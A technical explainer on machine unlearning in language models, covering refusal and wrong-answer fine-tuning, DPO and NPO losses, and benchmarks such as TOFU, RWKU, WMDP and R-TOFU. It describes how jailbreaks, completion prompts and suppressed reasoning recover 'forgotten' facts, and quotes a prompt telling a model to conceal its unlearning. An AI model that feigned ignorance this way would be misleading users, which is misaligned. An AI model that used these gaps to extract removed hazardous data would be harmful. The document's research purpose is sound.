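# Training a language model to refuse or answer wrongly about content it should forget

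## What refusal and wrong-answer training are meant to achieve

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer shows, or no longer holds, some chosen piece of information. The practice predates chatbots. Lizzo and Heck (2026) recount in *Unlearning in LLMs* that privacy regulation prompted the early work, and that one early design split the training data into shards so that deleting a record meant retraining only part of the model. This design is little help with a large language model that has already been trained. Such a model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of web pages and books, and afterwards it may be able to repeat a private person's details, passages of a copyrighted novel, or technical material that could help someone do harm. Removing the offending documents and training again from scratch is usually too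 expensive. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also notes that the size of the corpus makes it hard to locate everything that bears on one target.

Developers therefore fine-tune the finished model, training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples. Two families of fine-tuning teach the model to give a different answer. Rejection fine-tuning (also called IDK tuning, rejection tuning or refusal-based unlearning) teaches it to answer questions about the target with "I don't know" or a similar stock reply. Incorrect-label construction (also called relabelling or counterfactual tuning) teaches it to give a false answer instead of the true one. The two main names come from the survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which classes both methods as suppression. Suppression aims to keep the information out of the model's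 answers, though it may stay in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers disagree about whether suppression counts as unlearning.

### One question and four replies

Suppose a model has learned from a set of made-up biographies that the mother of a novelist named Ilse Varnholt kept a lighthouse, and a user asks what Varnholt's mother did for a living. After an attempt at unlearning, the model will usually respond in one of four ways. It may still mention the lighthouse, which means the attempt has failed. It may refuse to answer, which is the goal of rejection fine-tuning. It may give a fluent but false answer, such as that she was a pharmacist, which is the goal of incorrect-label construction. Or it may produce gibberish, which is common even though no one intends it. When Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran several unlearning methods for *TOFU*, a test built on fictitious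 authors, one model's answer about an author's career plans broke down into "running running running".

The question about the lighthouse belongs to the *forget set*, the questions, answers or passages whose content the model should stop giving. The *retain set* contains examples that the model must still answer correctly, and many methods train on some of these to guard against damage. *Neighbouring content* is close to the target in subject or form but isn't part of it, such as the mother of another invented novelist or the birthplace of a real one. Damage tends to appear there first. In one of the runs that Maini and colleagues followed step by step, accuracy on the other invented authors dropped sharply along with accuracy on the forget set, while accuracy dropped less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts about the world.

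A *retain model* is a model trained without the forget set. Researchers usually compare unlearned models with it because a model trained on nothing about Ilse Varnholt has nothing about her to forget. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard aim of unlearning as approximating the retain model's behaviour, but notes that nobody can normally build one for a large language model. Researchers can build a small substitute when the forget set comes from a recent round of fine-tuning rather than from the original training.

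Yuan and colleagues found that a retain model, when asked about the content to be forgotten, mostly makes something up instead of admitting ignorance. The language model GPT-4o, used as an automated judge, classed its output as hallucination (plausible but false) on 74% of the forget-set questions. For example, the true record of one invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, gives the father as a civil engineer and the mother as unemployed. The retain model, which had never seen the record, made them a makeup artist and a research scientist. Wrong answers therefore come closer than refusals to the textbook standard of behaving like a model that never saw the data, and Ren and colleagues describe them as imitating a model unfamiliar with the data. Whether the retain model's tendency not to refuse counts against refusals or against the standard depends on why anyone wanted the information removed.

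### Three purposes and what each demands

If Varnholt were a real person, she might ask the developer to delete her data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to erasure when, as Ren and colleagues summarize it, their data are no longer necessary, the processing was unlawful, or they withdraw consent. Maini and colleagues have such requests in mind, and picture the typical applicant as a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. These requests set the most demanding goal in one respect, because they concern the data and not only the model's answers. Ren and colleagues think legal compliance may require strong guarantees of removal, and a later survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), states that "refusal alone does not establish removal".

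A stock refusal that appears for one name and not for others reveals that the name is in the forget set. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) treats templated refusals as a high-confidence signal of this and mentions the usual name for the problem, the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. A false answer avoids this pattern but gives readers false information about a real person. Yuan and colleagues worry that readers may believe and repeat it, and that the person may then have to publish the true facts to correct it, which is a poor outcome for someone who asked for privacy.

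A more modest purpose is to prevent disclosure. A company may only want its model not to recite a client's records or a chapter of a novel, and may not much mind what remains in the weights. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) adopts this as its practical goal, seeking the least possible leakage of the target knowledge in the model's responses. It does so after finding that the retain model in TOFU leaked at a high rate under direct questioning, although it had never seen the target. The model had learned the general pattern of the invented biographies and could often guess the answers. A developer who cares about disclosure must count a correct guess as a leak, so this goal is stricter about answers than the textbook one, but it places no requirement on the weights. Refusal suits it well, provided the model refuses however the user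 words the question.

The third purpose is to keep hazardous knowledge, such as methods useful for making a biological weapon, from users who would misuse it. Sources disagree about whether suppressing outputs is enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that it may be. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning because such safeguards are weak. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but adversaries get round the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. They argue that an unlearned model would be safer because a successful jailbreak would find no hazardous knowledge to extract. Suppressing outputs seems unlikely to be enough, since the users who matter most here will try hardest to get round it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly credits behavioural suppression only with holding,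 under standard conditions, against outsiders who can do no more than send prompts. Success for this purpose therefore means that the information stays out of reach under attack. The model must also forget a whole field from a limited sample of it, whereas a deletion request concerns a definite list of facts. Because some of that field is also useful to defenders, Li and colleagues propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers.

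### The training objective

Language models train on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the training loss is large when it gave the actual next token a low probability. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, Maini and colleagues compute the loss over the answer only:

$$\ell(q,a;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

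Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $a_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. If the model gives each token of "She kept a lighthouse" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives each token a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Ordinary training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

Unlearning by fine-tuning nearly always minimises a sum of two parts:

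$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss acts on the content to be forgotten, while the retain loss, weighted by $\lambda$, protects everything else. Ren and colleagues list two usual choices for the retain loss. One is the ordinary loss $\ell$ on retain-set examples, which continues to train the model on the right answers. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which here penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions on retain-set text. Unlearning is meant to take little compute, so Maini and colleagues draw one retain-set example at random for each forget-set example. The compute required then grows with the size of the forget set rather than the size of the whole corpus.

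Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The oldest and simplest choice is gradient ascent, which takes the ordinary loss on the true answer and reverses its sign:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(q,a;\theta)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the forget set. Minimising this quantity makes the lighthouse less and less probable but doesn't specify what should become more probable instead. The quantity also has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, in a simple classifier, the updates to the weights stay near full strength even after the model has stopped predicting the answer, so training keeps changing the model after it has forgotten. When they used gradient ascent alone, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero, and its output turned into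 gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse.

The alternative is to name a replacement. Write $\tilde a$ for an answer that gives nothing away, and train on it in the ordinary direction:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(q,\tilde a;\theta)]$$

Training on $\tilde a$ is called rejection fine-tuning when $\tilde a$ is "I don't know" and incorrect-label construction when it is a wrong answer such as "She was a pharmacist". Both methods minimize the same loss, which cannot fall below zero, whereas gradient ascent can increase its loss without limit. Wrong-answer training resembles model editing, which revises single facts inside a model. Qiu and colleagues distinguish the two by their aims, since editing is meant to install a specific new fact and unlearning doesn't require one.

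As its formula shows, the replacement loss directly raises only the probability of $\tilde a$. The true answer becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. After training, the model may be nearly certain to begin with "I don't know". But the loss doesn't measure what the model would write after a different opening, such as "Her mother kept a", and "lighthouse" may still be the most likely next word there.

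### Direct preference optimisation

One way to push on the true answer directly, while still naming a replacement, is preference optimisation. It began as a method for making chatbots more agreeable. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reduced the procedure to a single loss, usually abbreviated DPO:

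$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(a^{+}\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{+}\mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(a^{-}\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{-}\mid q)}\right)\right]$$

The preferred answer is $a^{+}$ and the other is $a^{-}$. For unlearning, $a^{+}$ is typically the refusal, though it can also be a false answer, and $a^{-}$ is the true answer from the forget set. The reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction shows how much an answer's probability has risen or fallen since training began. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

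Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the original model gives "She kept a lighthouse" a probability of 0.5 and "I don't know" a probability of 0.001. Before the first step, both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are 0, so $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Some steps later, the probability of the refusal has risen to 0.1 and that of the true answer has fallen to 0.005, a hundredfold change in each. The two logarithms are now 4.61 and −4.61. Their difference is 9.21, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.92. Since $\sigma(0.92)$ is about 0.72, the loss has fallen to 0.34. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient is also proportional to $\sigma$ of the same quantity with its sign reversed. In the example this factor falls from 0.50 to 0.28, so pairs the model already orders correctly count for less. When they left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

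The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. It would be the same 0.34 even if the refusal's probability had fallen tenfold, to 0.0001, while the true answer's fell a hundred-thousandfold. A low DPO loss therefore shows that the refusal has become more likely relative to the true answer, but not that the model will refuse.

Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer. Their negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the term that makes the true answer less likely, so, like gradient ascent, it specifies no replacement. The term's effect weakens once the answer has become improbable, and in their analysis the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. NPO's output is also more readable, though not necessarily true. Yuan and colleagues quote an NPO-trained model that, when asked about an invented Kuwaiti author, Basil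 Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, gave the name Fatima Al-Sabah, which it had not been trained on. A model can evidently produce plausible falsehoods without any wrong answers in its training data.

Two details of naming and notation cause confusion in this literature. The method that Maini and colleagues call "Preference Optimization" is rejection fine-tuning. They found the original DPO loss unstable, so they use plain fine-tuning on refusals plus a retain loss. Zhang and colleagues multiply the DPO loss by an extra factor of $1/\beta$, which rescales it without moving its minimum.

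### Three test beds

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few public benchmarks, each better suited to one of the purposes than to the others.

TOFU is the benchmark closest to a deletion request. Maini and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all. A researcher fine-tunes a model on the whole collection and then tries to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 of them). Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning, and making a retain model only takes a second round of fine-tuning without the forget set. The benchmark also has questions on the remaining authors, real authors and general world facts, to measure damage to knowledge increasingly distant from the forget set. In a first draft, GPT-4 gave most of the fictitious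 authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers", so Maini and colleagues fixed birthplaces, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance. The guessing retain model above suggests that this only partly solved the repetition. Another limitation of the artificial setup is that a few rounds of fine-tuning on tidy question-and-answer pairs poorly imitate how a model absorbs a fact from many scattered documents.

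Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built *RWKU* to meet that second objection. Its targets are 200 very famous people, such as Stephen King, chosen by their Wikipedia page views, and its questions are ones that LLaMA3 8B could already answer. The 13,131 probes of the forgotten material comprise 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions, and 6,984 adversarial prompts that try to draw the information out. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring content, which Jin and colleagues found by following the links on each person's Wikipedia page and keeping well-known subjects that are closely related to the target but not wholly part of it. Researchers get only a name and a model, with no forget set or retain set for training, and may have the model write the text that it will then unlearn. Jin and colleagues defend this as realistic, since giving the model sensitive documents a second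 time could leak them again. The benchmark has no retain model for comparison, and its choice of targets is open to doubt. Maini and colleagues ask what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star, and expect real deletion requests to come from people who are rare in the data. RWKU is best taken as a test of whether a model can withhold something it has learned from many sources.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, serves the third purpose. Li and colleagues had specialists write 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover material that borders on dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, to keep the benchmark from becoming a manual. Each has four options, so a model that guesses will score 25%. The training material for unlearning is separate from the questions and consists of research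 papers for biology and GitHub documents for cybersecurity. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry, where they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage. They also introduced an unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains the model's internal activations rather than its answers. It pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and keeps those on ordinary text near their original values. In Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and lowered accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge by one percentage point.

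WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark, and Li and colleagues take the highest-scoring letter from A to D as the model's answer, so a refusal cannot be recorded. After refusal training, a model that would decline every one of these questions in conversation will still get the same WMDP score if the correct letter scores highest as often as before.

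## Writing refusals and training the model on them

Rejection fine-tuning needs questions about the target, a refusal for each question, and some retain-set examples to train on alongside them. Training takes little compute once the data exist. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports runs of about 15 minutes on two data-centre graphics cards for a forget set of 100 questions. Most of the important decisions come before training: where the questions come from, what the refusal should be, and which loss to use.

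### Preparing the questions

In TOFU the questions already exist. Maini and colleagues keep the forget set's own questions, discard the true answers, and replace each one with a reply drawn at random from a pool of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer". If Ilse Varnholt were one of the authors to forget, her 20 questions would keep their wording, and the one about her mother might now have the answer "I'm drawing a blank on that one." The retain-set examples keep their true answers. The loss adds the two parts with equal weight:

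$$L_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,[\ell(q, a_{\text{IDK}};\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,[\ell(q, a;\theta)]$$

Here $a_{\text{IDK}}$ is the refusal drawn for question $q$, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss on the answer. Maini and colleagues make five passes over the forget set, updating the weights after every 32 question-answer pairs. On the 1% task, which has 40 questions to forget, this comes to between six and fifteen updates, depending on whether the 32 includes the retain-set pairs. The number of passes matters because the two halves of the loss conflict. Llama-2-7B's general usefulness first dropped sharply while its behaviour on the forget set moved towards the retain model's. Later in training, its usefulness gradually recovered and some of the forgetting was lost.

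RWKU supplies only a name, so the model has to write its own questions. Jin and colleagues give it a one-sentence introduction to the person and ask it to generate a question "based on what you know about" them. They then pair each question with a refusal instead of the model's own answer. They summarize the method using a single refusal, "I do not know the answer", but their implementation notes and sample data show that they used TOFU's 100 templates. They train for three passes over these pairs. Unlike the TOFU loss, theirs has no retain term, so the training data includes no questions that the model should still answer.

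Questions written this way are of uneven quality. Of the six samples that Jin and colleagues give for Stephen King, three ask about the town in Maine where King sets many stories. Another asks which 1977 novel became the film *Carrie*, although the book appeared in 1974. The wrong date probably does little harm, since the model learns to refuse the question either way. The repetition is more of a concern, because a model that keeps asking about the same few facts will produce a training set that misses much of what it knows. A developer who uses this method should at least remove duplicates and check the range of subjects.

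Singh and colleagues wanted facts that a model had learned in its original training but that were less famous than Stephen King. Their dataset, Less Prominent Facts, has 100 questions to forget about five historical events, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. Language models drafted the questions and people checked the answers. For the retain set, they chose events similar to each target, such as Apollo 11 for Challenger, and used 400 questions for training and another 100, on different events, for testing. Choosing similar events is sensible. Maini and colleagues also expect the best retain set to resemble the forget set, but they point out that finding such a set outside a benchmark will itself be a problem.

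### Choosing the refusal

The 100 refusal templates in TOFU's pool have many different endings but few different openings. About seventy begin with "I" or a contraction such as "I'm", and about twenty begin with "That" or "That's". The opening largely determines whether the model will refuse, since each later word depends on the words before it. A larger pool makes the refusals less monotonous and stops the model from becoming nearly certain of one exact string. Maini and colleagues don't compare training on one template with training on many, so they don't show whether a larger pool also makes the refusals more robust.

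In almost all of the templates, the model claims ignorance. Some also misstate how it was trained. For example, "That hasn't been included in my training data" is false, because the model was trained on that data shortly before. Only a few templates, such as "Sorry, I am unable to answer that", are refusals without a stated reason, and none includes the actual reason, for example that the developer has removed information about this person on request. Jin and colleagues made the pretence explicit in a different method, which uses a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt instructs the model to answer as if it had never known the target, and adds, "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything."

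The best kind of refusal depends on the purpose. For hazardous knowledge, refusing openly does no harm, because people already expect chatbots to refuse such requests. For a deletion request, stating the reason would confirm to anyone who asked that the person had applied for removal. A claim of ignorance reveals less, but it is false as long as the facts remain in the weights, and a user who later gets the model to produce them will have good reason to distrust its other claims of ignorance.

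Singh and colleagues tested two refusal wordings with their method, JensUn, which trains the model towards one fixed refusal instead of a pool. With "No idea", the model answered none of the 100 forget questions correctly under any phrasing they tried, down from 76% before training. The result was the same with "Don't know that". They also had a language model compare the unlearned model's replies to ordinary requests with the original's, where a win rate of 0.5 means equal quality. The win rate was 0.48 for "No idea" and 0.44 for "Don't know that", a gap too small to mean much with at most a few hundred replies. They conclude that the method does not depend on the exact wording. The test supports this for short claims of ignorance, but it didn't include a longer refusal or one that gives a reason for declining.

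### Choosing the loss

JensUn also changes the loss. The ordinary loss on a refusal has its steepest slope at the very start, when the refusal is still improbable, and Singh and colleagues argue that this early push does lasting damage to the rest of the model. They replace it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ that compares each of them with their average $M$:

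$$\text{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the forget set, $P$ is the model's prediction for the next token, and $Q$ puts all its probability on the next token of the refusal. The method repeats the refusal until it is as long as the original answer. If "No idea" is two tokens, for example, a six-token answer becomes "No idea No idea No idea". The trained model's raw output can contain the same repetition, and Singh and colleagues suggest filtering it into a normal sentence before users see it. For the retain set, $P$ is still the model's prediction, but $Q$ is the original model's prediction at the same point. This trains the model to reproduce its old behaviour on these questions, including its mistakes.

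The difference between the losses is easiest to see in their gradients, which determine how hard each training step pushes. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token of the refusal. Singh and colleagues show that the total size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores is

$$2(1-q_k) \;\text{ for the ordinary loss,} \qquad q_k(1-q_k)\log\frac{1+q_k}{q_k} \;\text{ for JensUn.}$$

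If $q_k$ starts at 0.001, the gradient of the ordinary loss is about 2.0, its maximum, while JensUn's is about 0.007. When $q_k$ reaches 0.5, the gradients are 1.0 and 0.27. Both methods use a retain loss that compares the model with the original model, so the retain gradient is zero before the first step. The first updates under the ordinary loss therefore push hard towards refusing, with no opposing gradient at the start, whereas under JensUn the refusal and retain gradients both start near zero and grow together.

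On Less Prominent Facts, the model trained with the ordinary refusal loss and a Kullback–Leibler retain term still answered 1% of the forget questions. It forgot almost as completely as with JensUn, but the side effects were larger. Accuracy on the test questions about neighbouring events fell from 60.1% to 51.3%, compared with 56.0% for JensUn, and the win rate fell to 0.36. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Singh and colleagues list only two learning rates (the size of the training steps) for the ordinary loss, and a value between them might have done less damage. But at the lower rate, the win rate had already fallen to 0.42 when the model had forgotten very little, which fits their account of early harm.

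The same search shows that refusal training can depend sharply on the learning rate. The model could still answer 66% of the forget questions in at least one phrasing after training at one millionth, but only 1% at three millionths. Maini and colleagues likewise found one millionth too small to change the weights much and chose a value ten times larger. This may help to explain an odd result in RWKU. Jin and colleagues scored replies to plain questions about the target by the percentage of the true answer's wording they contained. Their refusal recipe lowered the score from 76.4 to 13.4 on LLaMA3 8B, but only from 47.4 to 46.6 on the smaller Phi-3 Mini. Singh and colleagues later reran the recipe on Phi-3 with settings carried over from RWKU, including a learning rate of half a millionth, and again saw little change.

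But a low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because JensUn worked on the same model at a rate only slightly higher. In that run, JensUn trained on long passages about the targets, while the refusal recipe used short questions, so the two runs differed in more than the loss. If refusal training has no effect, a larger learning rate is still worth trying before giving up on the method.

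The other main alternative is DPO with the refusal as the preferred answer. Maini and colleagues abandoned it as unstable and published no figures for it, but Yuan and colleagues got results by adding a retain term to the DPO loss. They chose 20 real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew well and compared DPO with plain refusal training, using the same retain term for both. Their measure of forgetting runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the model's answers and probabilities move away from the truth. It rose from 0.30 in the original model to 0.82 with plain refusal training and 0.86 with DPO. DPO did more damage to the model's general knowledge, as the score on the TriviaQA quiz fell from 0.51 to 0.25 with plain refusal training and to 0.09 with DPO. Both versions also refused so many questions about other people that Yuan and colleagues scored their usefulness on those questions as zero, a failure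 that their answer-preservation loss is meant to prevent. On TOFU's 1% task, DPO forgot less than the other methods that train towards a refusal.

Plain refusal training looks safer on this evidence. RWKU's figures for DPO aren't relevant to this comparison, because Jin and colleagues used DPO to make the model prefer invented biographies over true ones.

### What the training changes in the model

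Plain refusal training lowers the probability of the true answer only by raising the probability of the refusal. Most of the drop can occur at the first token, so its apparent size depends on how one measures the answer's probability.

Suppose the true answer about Varnholt's mother is a sentence of 20 tokens beginning with "The", and that the original model gives each token a probability of 0.95 once it has the tokens before it. Refusal training teaches the model to open with "I", so the probability of "The" falls to 0.02. Suppose also that nothing else changes. The average token probability barely moves, from 0.95 to 0.90. Maini and colleagues use a different measure, the probability of the whole answer raised to the power of one over its length:

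$$p_\theta(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

This length-normalised probability falls from 0.95 to 0.78. The probability of the whole answer, the product of all 20 values, falls from 0.36 to 0.008. The table compares this case with one in which training lowers the probability of every token in the answer.

| Measure | Before training | Only the first token falls, to 0.02 | Every token falls, to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
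| Average token probability | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.36 | 0.008 | 0.00004 |

In the middle column, the model is nearly 50 times less likely to give the true answer than it was before training. But if someone supplies the word "The", the model completes the sentence with a probability of 0.38, the same as before training.

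Yuan and colleagues tracked the average token probability of the original answers during refusal training on TOFU's 5% task. It hardly moved, even though the model's replies quickly became refusals. They conclude that refusal training has little effect on the true answers. As the table shows, the chance of producing the whole answer can fall very far while the average stays nearly flat. But a large fall spread over the whole sentence would have lowered the average. Their result is therefore fairly good evidence that the training changed the opening of the answer and left most of the rest alone, at least for this model and this task.

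In RWKU, after Jin and colleagues trained LLaMA3 to refuse, its score fell by 63 points on plain questions about the target but by only 13.2 points, from 85.9 to 72.7, on fill-in-the-blank sentences. These sentences supply most of the true wording, so the model only has to add the missing piece. The smaller drop is what we would expect if the training had left the later parts of the answer intact. But the model could also have learned to refuse questions without treating fill-in-the-blank sentences as questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first token.

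The second clue avoids that difficulty because it involves no request. Jin and colleagues measured how well the model predicted ordinary passages about the target, the person it was supposed to forget, using a loss that should rise if the knowledge has gone. The loss was 226.7 before refusal training and 222.7 afterwards, so the model still predicted these passages as well as before. On passages about unrelated subjects, the loss fell by almost the same amount, from 230.4 to 226.6. Negative preference optimisation, which trains the model directly against true text about the target, raised the loss on passages about the target to 278.9.

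Training fewer weights weakened even the effect on questions. Jin and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The score on plain questions fell only to 49.6, and the fill-in-the-blank score barely changed, ending at 85.4.

In principle, DPO can lower the probability of tokens further into the true answer. Its loss includes the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in that answer, so training lowers the probability of each token given the text before it. The loss doesn't require the reduction to be even, though, and much of it could come from a few tokens. None of these experiments reports the probability at each position before and after training. A developer with access to the weights can easily measure this, and it is more informative than any single average.

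### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the working can contain the fact that the model leaves out of its answer. For example, the model might write that Varnholt grew up on the coast, where her mother kept the lighthouse, and then reply "I don't know." In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) built a version of TOFU to study this problem. They kept the fictitious authors and had GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning for each question, modelled on how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 works through similar questions about real authors. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on both the reasoning and the answers, and tried to make it forget.

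They compared three ways of placing the refusal. *Answer IDK* replaces only the final answer. The original reasoning stays in the training example but is excluded from the loss, so the model learns to refuse straight after reading the facts. *Direct IDK* replaces both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know". *Reasoned IDK* replaces the original reasoning with new reasoning about the question that becomes hesitant and ends in uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote these passages and was instructed not to invent facts or reach an answer.

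Yoon and colleagues rate each result on three scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

- Usefulness combines the quality and accuracy of answers about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts.
- Answer forgetting measures how little the final answers on the forget set resemble the true ones, in wording, meaning and factual content.
- Reasoning forgetting compares the working with the original reasoning step by step, and adds a rating by GPT-4o of how much of the true answer it still reveals.

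The score for each scale is the harmonic mean of its components, which stays low if any one component is low. The overall score is the plain average of the three scale scores. For Answer IDK on the 1% task, for example, it is (0.68 + 0.92 + 0.08) / 3, or 0.56.

| Where the refusal goes | Usefulness, 1% task | Answer forgetting, 1% task | Reasoning forgetting, 1% task | Overall, 1% task | Overall, 5% task | Overall, 10% task |
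|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (Answer IDK) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Flat refusal in reasoning and answer (Direct IDK) | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning towards uncertainty (Reasoned IDK) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Of the refusal methods, Reasoned IDK has the highest overall score on all three tasks, and Yoon and colleagues recommend it. They explain that training the model to reason coherently towards uncertainty blocks the inferences it could use to reconstruct the answer, while preserving its habit of reasoning well. Its lead is wide only on the 1% task. On the 5% task it scores almost the same as Answer IDK, and on the 10% task gradient ascent applied to the reasoning alone scores 0.45, better than any of the refusals.

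A developer also can't choose a method from the overall score alone, because the choice depends on whether users can read the model's working. Answer IDK averages 0.56 across the three equally weighted scales, although the model's working still contains nearly everything it was meant to forget. If users can read the working, that is a failure whatever the average. If the developer hides the working and cares only about the final answer, Answer IDK is clearly the best of the three on the 1% task, and it reduces usefulness less than Reasoned IDK does. With the larger forget set of the 10% task, however, it scores only 0.26 for answer forgetting, below Reasoned IDK's 0.39. All of these figures come from one model, and from reasoning that another model wrote for it.

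Reasoning models add a difficulty, because whoever runs the model can interfere with its reasoning. Yoon and colleagues tested two such interventions on the 1% task. ZeroThink forces the reasoning section to be empty, and LessThink fills it with a short statement that the model can answer without much thought. Under normal conditions, the model trained with Direct IDK seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth pass over the data, judging by how many words its answers shared with the true ones. (This is hard to reconcile with its score of 0.34 for answer forgetting in the main comparison.) Under either intervention, the same model's answers again overlapped heavily with the true ones. The model had learned to begin its reasoning with a refusal, and much of the refusal disappeared when it could no longer write that beginning itself. Tests of a reasoning model therefore have to include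 runs with the reasoning suppressed, even if the developer never plans to offer it in that form.

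## Constructing wrong answers and training the model on them

Incorrect-label construction requires writing wrong answers that suit each question, whereas rejection fine-tuning can use the same refusal for every question. The developer has to decide where the false answers come from, how many to teach for each question, and whether the true answer may appear among them. The last choice can determine whether an observer can work out the truth from the trained model.

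### Random labels in classifiers

The method comes from image classification, where wrong answers are easy to make. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, so a developer can make it forget a picture of a handwritten 7 by relabeling the picture as a 3 and training on it again. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) made a model forget a whole class by giving every example in it a random incorrect label. To make it forget a few chosen examples, they replaced the originals in the training set with a small number of copies, each with a random incorrect label. A few rounds of training were then enough to make the model forget. The developer has to keep the sensitive data during this training, which Graves and colleagues consider acceptable because the GDPR allows up to a month for removal.

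In *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, Li and Ghosh (2023) trained the classifier on each deleted example with every wrong label, instead of one drawn at random. A deleted 7, for example, became nine copies, each labelled as a different wrong digit. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, test accuracy was 99.02% after deleting 100 examples. After deleting 600, it fell to 96.99%, compared with 99.14% for a classifier retrained without them. The relabelled classifier still classified 97.67% of the 600 deleted digits correctly, compared with 99.00% for the retrained one. A classifier can recognise a 7 it has never seen, so these figures can't show whether it has forgotten a particular picture. Li and Ghosh call their method's effectiveness "self-explanatory" and report no test that distinguishes remembering a deleted picture from recognising the digit in it.

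Most of this work tries to imitate the retrained classifier, which would still call the 7 a 7. In *Learning to Unlearn*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023) require the classifier to get every deleted image wrong, which they consider a stronger goal. They argue that a retrained network can still leak information about a deleted image because it interpolates so well between similar ones. They also separate two easily confused training objectives. One raises the loss on the true class and leaves the choice of wrong class open, like gradient ascent in language models. The other lowers the loss on a particular wrong class, like the replacement loss in language models.

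*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) returns to the goal of matching the retrained classifier. It trains the classifier on adversarial examples, which are copies of the forgotten images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. This lowers the classifier's confidence on the originals. After the classifier had forgotten a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, attacks designed to detect whether an image was in the training set did no better than guessing.

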